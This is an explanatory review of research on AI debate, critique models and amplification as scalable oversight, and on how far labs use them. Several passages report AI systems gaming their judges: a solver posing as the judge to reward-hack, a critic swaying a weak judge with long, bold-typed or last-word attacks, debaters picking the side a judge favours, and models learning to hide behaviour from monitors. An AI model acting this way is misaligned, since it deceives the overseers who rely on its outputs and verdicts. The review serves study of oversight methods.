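*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection, but its judges could see only the passages of a story that debaters quoted. The debaters were mostly experienced student debaters from New York University. This time judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. Many of their mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence, which is hard to do when an opponent can quote it. However, debate didn't help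 when the debaters were GPT-4.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with models. The judge again couldn't read the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that did best with the judge. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes, as *Confirmation bias* describes.

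More skill in arguing helped the judge when the arguer had an opponent and hurt the judge when there wasn't one. This is the best early evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But in these debates a text settled the question, and the liar's opponent could quote it.

Later that year, DeepMind's *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer at random. Debate also beat the judge working alone on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in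 debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

Readers of the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argued about what would make a consultant fair. One suggested training the consultant to be convincing, with a tiny extra reward for being wrong. If it still told the truth after that, honesty would have to be an advantage in convincing that judge, not just a tendency the model had before training.

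### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong view on the questions beforehand, which their paper lists as a limitation. Real supervisors often have one, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Human judges were 70.1% accurate after a debate. Models playing people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5% when the debaters knew those backgrounds, and GPT-4o without such a role reached 69.8%.

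The most detailed study of this question is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked the statement they thought was true, read the debate and picked again.

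The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for people and for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
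| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

People who heard a consultant instead of a debate went from 51.25% to 48.75%, so the consultant didn't help them. Claude Sonnet 4 also got significantly worse after a consultancy, falling from 84.38% to 76.56%. For this model, the problem may therefore be long persuasion in general, whether one-sided or two-sided, rather than debate specifically.

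The human result is encouraging but less solid than the title suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 picked the right statement before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing between two statements would get 46 right on average, so if people were guessing at first, their score would tend to rise from 38 if they guessed again. A group of 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about one time in eleven. The final gap between debate and consultancy was nine points, too small to be convincing with groups of this size. The experiment shows that people changed their minds in the right direction on balance, but not that debate made them good judges.

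Combining several people's verdicts worked better. A majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Across the pooled human judgments, accuracy was 61.3%, but it was 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts before training, but would still have to pay for the many debates that produced them.

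Most of the model judges already knew the answers, and a judge that starts at 93% accuracy has little room to improve through debate. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, which brought their overall starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.25% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.79% to 60.86%, but barely changed that of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward the beliefs it had been assigned, with its accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% when they were true and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when they were false.

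That last result is hard to interpret, because a model with a false belief written into its instructions may just be following them, while a mistaken person isn't following instructions. So the title's contrast between people and models compares people who lacked the knowledge with models that either had it or were acting as if they didn't.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal in May 2026, measured whether a judge can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which matters to a developer who uses debate to train the model. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. Neither debater was assigned an answer to defend, and the only information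 withheld from the judge was the test used to determine whether the solution was correct.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right answers and wrong answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP counts the cases a judge correctly puts in a class, FP those it wrongly puts there, and FN those it misses. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "right" and "wrong". If 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41. This matters because judges tend to agree with whoever they have just heard.

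| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are large, and they come mainly from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. Approving wrong solutions is the error a developer should most want to avoid, because it trains the model to produce more of them.

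Debate failed for the last two pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked the solutions less when a critic was present. In consultancies, the gpt-oss judge independently worked through the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Both pairs had both problems, so five pairs are too few to tell which matters more.

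How much debate helped also depended on the judge's instructions and which model was the judge. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points because the judge's score without a critic rose. Under the original instructions, replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model cut the gain to 3.3 points. Consultancy with the bigger judge scored 0.805, close to the 0.833 for debate with the smaller judge, so a developer who can use a better judge may not need debate.

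After adding a mathematics task in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Together, the two results suggest that debate helps judges in a middle range of ability, since weaker judges can't make use of the critic and much stronger ones hardly need it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's success rose steadily with its general ability, while the debaters' ability made little difference to who won. If so, debate may be least useful where the gap between people and AI systems is widest.

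The researchers also removed everything after the critic's first statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges still reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The gain came from having an independent critic look at the answer once, so the result is as much about criticism as about debate.

### Sincere debaters and debaters who may agree

In most experiments, lying means defending an answer that the researchers have marked as wrong. But a model that believes the wrong answer isn't lying in the usual sense, and may argue for it as well as an honest debater would. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas.

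In one experiment, researchers asked four models about 300 dilemmas and opinion questions several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. Then they let a model choose which side to defend in front of a judge whose described personality clashed with the model's own view. Models tended to choose the side the judge would like, but they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as better written, particularly for clarity and relevance.

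The persuasion result gives some support to the idea that honesty has an advantage, but the advantage comes from arguing for what the model believes, which may be false. The preference for pleasing the judge is also a bad sign for training, because a model that chooses its own answer may choose the one the judge already favours. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, so a badly arranged debate can reward a debater for speaking second instead of for being right.

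Letting debaters change their answers might avoid the trouble caused by arguing for a fixed one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of strong models very hard multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for up to five turns. In the alternative, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

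| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

This is a poor result for debate. One of the two models was right each time, so a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. Double consultancy, which had the same number of turns, beat debate in eight of the twelve combinations of judge, models and test.

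The success of collaboration means less than it seems to, though. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and judges accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so in effect the models usually made the decision. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who always believed that model would have done even better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and a developer who could safely assume this would have much less need for scalable oversight.

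### Why the results disagree

Differences in why the judge is ignorant explain much of the disagreement. If the judge hasn't seen a text, one quotation can settle the matter, and debate does well. If the judge can see everything but can't follow it, debate helps only if it produces a point the judge can check, such as a counterexample to a computer program. The judge may not be able to check a disputed step in graduate-level chemistry.

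Judges' prior knowledge also makes the results harder to interpret. A judge who already knows the answers has less to gain from a debate, and one who is confidently wrong may not listen. The same debates can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline they are compared with, as they did in Kenton's 2024 paper.

The debates are also very short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater 300 words, and Elasky and colleagues gave theirs two rounds of speeches. Debates that short have little space for the long exchanges that Irving and colleagues' theory describes, or for obfuscated arguments. So the finding that rebuttals add nothing may hold only for tasks where one good objection is enough.

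None of these experiments comes close to judging a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, the task Julian Michael described in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

### Training on debate

A more accurate verdict is useful for training only if the model that learns from it improves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge and were trained with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which shifts a model towards the better of two outputs without a separate reward model. But because they had to defend assigned answers, they could learn to argue better without learning to pick the right answer, which is what a developer would want from a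 released model.

Two projects from 2026 let the model choose its own answer. In one of them, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, another attacked it, and a much smaller Llama model decided whether the solution was right. Solutions became more accurate during training and ended up better than those from training with a consultant and the same judge, but worse than those from training with the correct answers as the reward. With a stronger judge, the methods' results were too close to tell apart.

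The critic, meanwhile, learned to attack every solution. It strongly criticized correct solutions as incomplete and inadequate, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In the longer format, the critic even began by saying that a solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the other side could no longer reply. Surprisingly, the solutions kept improving, perhaps because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

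Wells and colleagues did only one run of each kind and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. They describe the results as signs of life, which seems about right.

DeepMind's August 2026 experiment is the strongest evidence that debate can work as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Each debate went as follows:

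1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solves a hard mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the same model in a different role, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes, she scores 0.75 and he scores 0.25.

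The baseline was the same setup without Bob. In this baseline, Alice learned to add remarks to her solutions in which she posed as the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written reasoning shrank from around 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob present, her accuracy rose and then stayed up. At their best points, the three kinds of training compare like this:

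| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between an AI judge and a perfect one:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Two points are not much, and the statistics somewhat understate the uncertainty because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on stability, and their reasoning is sound.

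A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is more useful than one whose accuracy peaks only briefly.

The main weakness is Bob, the critic, who won almost every debate when there was no word limit by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Even with the limit, he used bold type and nitpicked the wording of problems. The researchers think debate training will probably produce a critic who fools the judge unless the rules prevent it. A word limit does prevent it, but it also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

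Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that a dishonest Bob is acceptable because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. In their account, people design the rules and audit the results, while models do the judging, which was a person's job in 2018.

Some other tests were encouraging. When the team weakened the judge further, letting Alice reply to Bob made up for most of the loss. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, though a model with a learned habit of deception would be a harder test. Less encouragingly, Bob improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

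It is also unclear whether Bob, the critic, needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic solved this problem, and also selecting the best critiques made almost no difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia's main analysis used only 28 questions. Selection also can't produce tricks that a model would never have tried, so real training may need a critic that improves along with the model.

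### Gains at equal computing cost

No published training study shows that debate beats simpler feedback with the same amount of computing. In DeepMind's experiment, only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and debate took more steps to reach its peak. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that debate needed more computing but did not give the baseline an equal amount.

The evidence on single verdicts is mixed. In a preliminary test on code, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gave the judge a second independent consultant. The addition didn't significantly help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair worse, so extra text alone doesn't explain debate's gain on the larger pair. Arcadia Alignment let the solver think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal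 mathematical proofs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, double consultancy beat debate with the same number of turns.

These controls leave out the alternatives a lab would probably consider first, such as a stronger judge or a single critique. On code, a stronger judge closed most of the gap, and one critique did as well as a full debate while using less compute.

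## How much of either method do production systems use?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not known to have trained any released model on debate verdicts, or on the answers of a person helped by copies of a model. Parts of both methods are in use, though. Models at all three companies criticise or grade AI-written work, and Anthropic uses the results in training.

The table lists the known cases by level of adoption, from 1 (a published experiment) to 4 (the only source of a released model's training signal).

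| Practice | Lab | What it shares with the 2018 methods | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Nearly all of debate, with a model as judge | 1 |
| Prover-verifier games, 2024 | OpenAI | A persuasive liar and a weak judge | 1 |
| Code review and action monitoring | OpenAI | Criticism of another model's work | 2 |
| Automatic rating of answers | Google DeepMind | A model as judge | 2, perhaps 3 |
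| Critics that help human raters | OpenAI | Criticism shown to a human judge | 3 intended in 2024, present use undisclosed |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Self-criticism, then training on the improved answer | 3 |

### Critics at OpenAI

A critique model points out errors in another model's output. This uses half of the debate method, because it helps the judge find flaws but includes no argument for the answer.

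In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early critique model on critiques written by people. Its critiques helped both people and other models find problems in texts such as summaries, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Raters who had its critiques caught more bugs than raters working alone.

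CriticGPT learned to write critiques that raters liked. Unlike a debater, it was not playing a zero-sum game, and the model that had written the code did not have to answer the critiques.

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to integrate similar models into its RLHF labeling process. That would be level 3, since any model trained on those labels would get part of its training signal from AI-written criticism. It is unclear how widely OpenAI adopted this practice, or whether its raters use such models now.

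The evidence for level 2 is better. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, an undated job advertisement, describes oversight systems "used in practice today, both internally and externally". Its examples are code review and monitoring the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. Both look for problems in what a model has written or done.

The same advertisement asks the new researcher to develop "techniques for feeding oversight signals back into training". This suggests that OpenAI had not yet made the move from level 2 to level 3 routine for these systems. (Job advertisements are loosely worded, and a company may also hire people to improve something it already does.)

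OpenAI wants to make that move without compromising the "reliability and independence" of the oversight. Google DeepMind's plan warns that if a monitor's verdicts become the reward, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it. Suppose a code reviewer notices nine kinds of shortcut and misses a tenth. Training against the reviewer discourages the nine and leaves the tenth as the easiest way to a high score. The developer also loses an independent check, because training has rewarded the model for getting past it. A lab may therefore deliberately keep a good critic at level 2.

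### A strong prover and a weak checker

In July 2024 OpenAI published a method called prover-verifier games, which it said made AI solutions "clearer, easier to verify, and more trustworthy". One model, the prover, solves a problem, and another, the verifier, judges the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that both were versions of GPT-4, with the verifier much the weaker of the two. Training went in rounds:

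1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the prover learns to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the new tricks among its examples.

*Improving legibility of LLM outputs* reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school math problems can end up writing solutions that are harder to follow. The researchers were trying to fix this side effect of ordinary training.

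Like the judge in debate, the verifier is weak and faces a prover trying to fool it. But the helpful and sneaky provers never respond to each other, so the verifier has to find the flaws without help. Training also requires knowing which solutions are correct. In this form, the game can make checkable work easier to read, but it can't supply a reward for work that nobody can check.

Only rumour links the 2024 game to released models. In August 2025 press reports attributed OpenAI's progress on hard-to-check tasks to a "universal verifier", a language model that looks things up while grading another model's answers. The technical details were unclear. One reader thought it sounded like prover-estimator debate, while another thought it was just a model acting as judge, with more computing power and better tools than usual. The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* (2025) reports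 that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help overcome the company's difficulties with GPT-5, but not that the model was trained using the 2024 game.

Even if OpenAI did use such a verifier, the verifier reportedly had more time and information than the model it was grading, whereas debate is meant for a judge that is weaker than the debaters.

### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

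Google DeepMind calls this research area "amplified oversight". Its 2025 plan sets the demanding target of feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. If the system wrote a contract of several thousand pages, the reviewer would have to know why it worded each clause as it did, including any reasons it had not mentioned.

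The plan presents the available methods as a series, with each one meant for tasks that defeat the one before:

- If a program can check the answer, use the program.
- If only people can recognise a good answer, use RLHF.
- If people miss too much, show them critiques written by a model.
- If they can't tell whether a critique is right, have another model criticise the critique, which leads to debate.

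The plan then briefly covers iterated amplification, together with recursive reward modelling, under "other recursive AI assistance". According to the plan, deciding which simpler tasks the helpers should learn is hard in recursive reward modelling.

The company intends to use amplified oversight in training. Its strategy against misalignment begins with getting good oversight with the AI system's own help, then training the system on it. Doing this with debate would be level 3 or 4. But the plan describes debate as research, and how people should take part in these protocols as "an open question". It also cites discouraging results. In experiments from 2024 that included RLHF, for example, language models debated about code in front of judges who had never programmed, and the findings were mostly negative.

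It also describes why test tasks are hard to choose. Debate adds nothing on tasks easy enough for RLHF to handle well, and training with debate "never gets off the ground" on tasks that are too hard for current models. The August 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a task in between, which moved the research forward, but it is still level 1.

Rohin Shah, who heads DeepMind's work on the alignment and safety of future systems, described some of the company's current practice in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded around the end of 2025. Speaking for himself, he said "we already use language models quite a lot", for example to run evaluations and rate other models' responses. The models rate these responses without a debate, and Shah did not say whether the ratings serve as rewards.

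*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on training a family of small, openly available models, shows how such a rater can influence training without supplying the reward. Google fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, as it had for Gemini. It then had a large model compare the new model's answers with those of older ones, and used these comparisons to choose training settings and limit reward hacking. This puts Gemma between levels 2 and 3. Google may have changed its methods since.

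Shah also thought that in the medium term the company would probably rely on control to argue that Gemini is safe from misalignment, at least when used internally. Control means monitoring a model and limiting what it can do, on the assumption that it might be untrustworthy. In the 2025 plan, debate is part of the first line of defence, and control is the second, in case training fails to produce an aligned model. So even the lab with the longest-running research on debate did not expect to base its safety argument on debate in the near future.

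Google probably doesn't use debate in production. If debate were already part of Gemini's training, the company's researchers would have had little reason to test, in the August 2026 paper, whether it beats an unaided AI judge on one type of problem. It is hard to infer much from the lack of an announcement, because Shah described Google as "very paranoid" about any statement of what it is doing, and Google DeepMind usually doesn't publish its work on turning existing safety techniques into everyday practice.

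### Constitutional AI at Anthropic

Anthropic comes closest to using both methods in training. Its method, constitutional AI, works in two stages.

1. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of Anthropic's written principles, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answer.
2. A model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. The comparisons then play the part that human choices play in RLHF.

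Anthropic has said publicly since 2023 that it trains its Claude models with constitutional AI. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a page from the investment firm Wing, says that this applies to every Claude model, but an investor is a weak source for such a broad claim. Anthropic has not made public how much of Claude's training signal comes from constitutional AI, as opposed to human raters or programs that check answers. Constitutional AI is at level 3 because it contributes to released models alongside other sources.

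The first stage closely resembles a round of iterated amplification. The model does extra work to produce a better answer than it would have given immediately, then learns to give that answer directly. As in amplification, the model isn't given correct answers to learn from. But nobody splits the question into smaller ones, and no person helps produce the answer. People contribute mostly by writing the principles, which the model has to interpret by itself.

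Constitutional AI also counts as debate under a broad definition, such as DeepMind's 2022 summary of the idea, that agents should critique themselves. That definition seems too broad, because the argument for debate depends on the two sides having opposite goals. A model that criticises its own draft has no opponent, and may miss the same problems it missed while writing it.

The labs may have adopted the part of debate that helps most at present. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, judges nearly always reached the same verdict. But that critic was a separate model, so the result is stronger evidence for independent review than for self-criticism.

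### Where reasoning models get their rewards

Reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before answering, became commercial products when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, a later generation, says its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". This description doesn't specify where the rewards come from on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a good memo.

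Irving thinks the labs fill this gap with models' own critiques. He told 80,000 Hours that a developer shows a model a finished piece of work, asks the model to judge it, and uses the verdict as a training signal. He believes the labs have done this since o1, but added, "I don't know for certain because I'm not at labs in that period". He had left DeepMind about nine months before o1 came out.

His belief is plausible, since Anthropic uses AI feedback openly and Shah says Google DeepMind has models rate each other's responses. If he is right, AI judgment is a level 3 component of training across the industry. But debate was supposed to improve on the method he describes, which was the baseline in Kenton and Janzer's experiment. There, the model in training learned to fool the judge. Irving said the labs' version works for some fuzzier tasks, "but eventually it breaks down".

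He says the labs plan to align more capable systems by training a model's character, monitoring it closely, and using "some version of scalable oversight", by which he means that models help supervise themselves as they get stronger. Relying on scalable oversight doesn't necessarily mean using debate. As late as May 2025, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, described training by debate as something a developer would do, not as current practice.

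Outside assessments may reveal more about OpenAI's practice. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and rules for publishing the findings. Because the assessors will examine monitoring, they seem more likely to learn how OpenAI uses critics for review than what its models are rewarded for.

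### Are reasoning models a form of amplification?

If reasoning models count as iterated amplification, then production systems use the method widely, because every leading lab now sells reasoning models. They resemble iterated amplification in that a model uses extra computation to get a better answer than it could give at once, and training then builds on that answer, so the next round starts with a better model.

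The Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method that Google DeepMind's plan mentions, is a simple version of this loop. The model attempts many questions and writes out its reasoning. The developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and trains the model on them:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D,\; y \sim M_n(Q)}\big[v(Q,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid Q)\big]$$

Here y is the reasoning together with the answer, and v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Labs now use more elaborate reinforcement learning, but the principle is similar. If the model solves a problem in two attempts out of ten, training makes the reasoning in those two more likely.

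Another similarity is that the model often breaks a hard question into parts, solves them one by one and combines the results, much as the person does in amplification. It writes out this reasoning as it goes. Shah explained that the design of current language models allows only a few reasoning steps in a row before the model has to write something down, so on hard problems the text serves as its working memory. A person can read this text and follow at least some of what the model is doing.

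Developers also distil reasoning models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its reasoning model R1. The small models acquired some of R1's skill without the same reinforcement learning.

The main difference from amplification is the term v. Amplification's formula has no such term because the new model learns whatever the assisted person answered. If all ten attempts at a problem contain the same mistake, v removes all ten, whereas amplification would train on the mistake. In this respect, reasoning models trained this way are closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification.

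| Method | How it gets a better answer | What decides that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person divides the question among copies of a model | The person's way of dividing and combining |
| AlphaGo Zero | A search through possible moves | The result of the game |
| Reasoning model on checkable tasks | Long reasoning, often several attempts | An answer key or a test |
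| Reasoning model on other tasks, if Irving is right | Long reasoning | A model's judgment |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The model criticises and rewrites its draft | Written principles, as the model reads them |

Reasoning models also choose their own steps, without a person directing them. Amplification relies on H's choices to pass human standards on to the model, whereas training a reasoning model keeps whatever steps lead to reward, even if a person wouldn't approve of or understand them. OpenAI found that rewarding only correctness can make solutions harder to follow, which is evidence that this matters. Shah, who is fairly optimistic, expects people to be able to monitor models' written reasoning for perhaps another four or five years, because models first learn to reason from human text and reinforcement learning is too inefficient to replace that with a language of their own.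 But being able to read the reasoning is a weaker condition than having a person direct it.

Distillation also works differently. In amplification, it trains a model to answer without deliberating. Reinforcement learning instead teaches a reasoning model to deliberate better, and the model still deliberates when customers use it. Google's Deep Think, for example, gets better results by using more computation on each question. DeepSeek's smaller, distilled models still write out their reasoning, and they are cheaper to run mainly because of their size.

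A weaker objection is that labs build reasoning models to make them more capable, while Christiano and colleagues wanted a safe way to train models. The purpose of a method doesn't change how it works, and amplification was also supposed to make models more capable. The difference in purpose matters only because it led labs to leave out the person in the loop, who was meant to keep the model aligned.

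Shah cited research showing that much of reasoning training teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it had already learned from human text, which suggests another difference from amplification. Amplification had the more ambitious goal of combining many small human judgments into answers to questions that no person could answer alone.

Reasoning models share amplification's basic loop but are not an example of the method. They would count as amplification if people decided how the model should divide its work and the model were trained on the resulting answers instead of an answer key. OpenAI's 2021 book-summary project came closer than any reasoning model is known to have, because people trained and judged every step, but it left out the final distillation.

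If labs train a model on its own judgment in tasks where no program can check the answer, they are building a training signal from scratch, as amplification was supposed to do. But they then have neither an answer key nor a person to catch mistakes that the model makes both when answering and when judging.

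## Why did human feedback reach production when debate and amplification did not?

RLHF was developed at the same lab as debate and amplification, in the same years and by some of the same people. Whatever kept the other two out of production therefore must not have applied to RLHF, which rules out several popular explanations. The best remaining explanation is that debate and amplification improved too little on simpler methods to justify the extra effort, at a time when the labs could mostly manage without them.

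### From a failed prototype to the default model

RLHF did not work on language at first. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried it in the summer of 2017 and failed. Christiano gives the same account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Their prototype used an older neural network design than the transformer, which current language models use, and didn't look promising enough to scale up.

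In 2017 OpenAI had a method that taught simulated robots to do backflips but didn't work on the kind of language model it would later sell. Christiano hoped to have a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year. Both took about 2.5 times as long as he had hoped.

In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Much of the work was engineering, because the team had to build tools for training language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. After Irving left, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team.

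The result was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers took prompts from their labelers and customers, collected examples of good answers, trained GPT-3 to imitate them, and then applied RLHF. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

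A model about 135 times smaller is much cheaper to run, so a company could use this result. It didn't mean that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. GPT-3 had the knowledge but often didn't do what people asked. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of explaining the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicted what text would come next on a web page. InstructGPT said that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home.

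In January 2022, after more than a year in beta, InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's API customers. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. The safety gains were smaller than the gains in usefulness. Axios reported that InstructGPT was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased.

It is disputed how much of this success came from RLHF itself. Christiano thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that the step from an imitation-trained version of GPT-3.5 to one trained with RLHF made a real but modest difference. He attributed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, more to its being a conversational assistant that anybody could easily try. A reader replied that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from earlier models. The same reader later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot,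 which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it hardly seemed viable as a product, and which had apparently been trained without RLHF. (That last part was an outsider's guess.)

The two views can be reconciled, because answers can improve modestly on average while the worst ones improve a lot, and a company selling a chatbot cares about the worst answers. Even on Christiano's lower estimate, RLHF improved a product that OpenAI already had.

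### A first step towards harder problems

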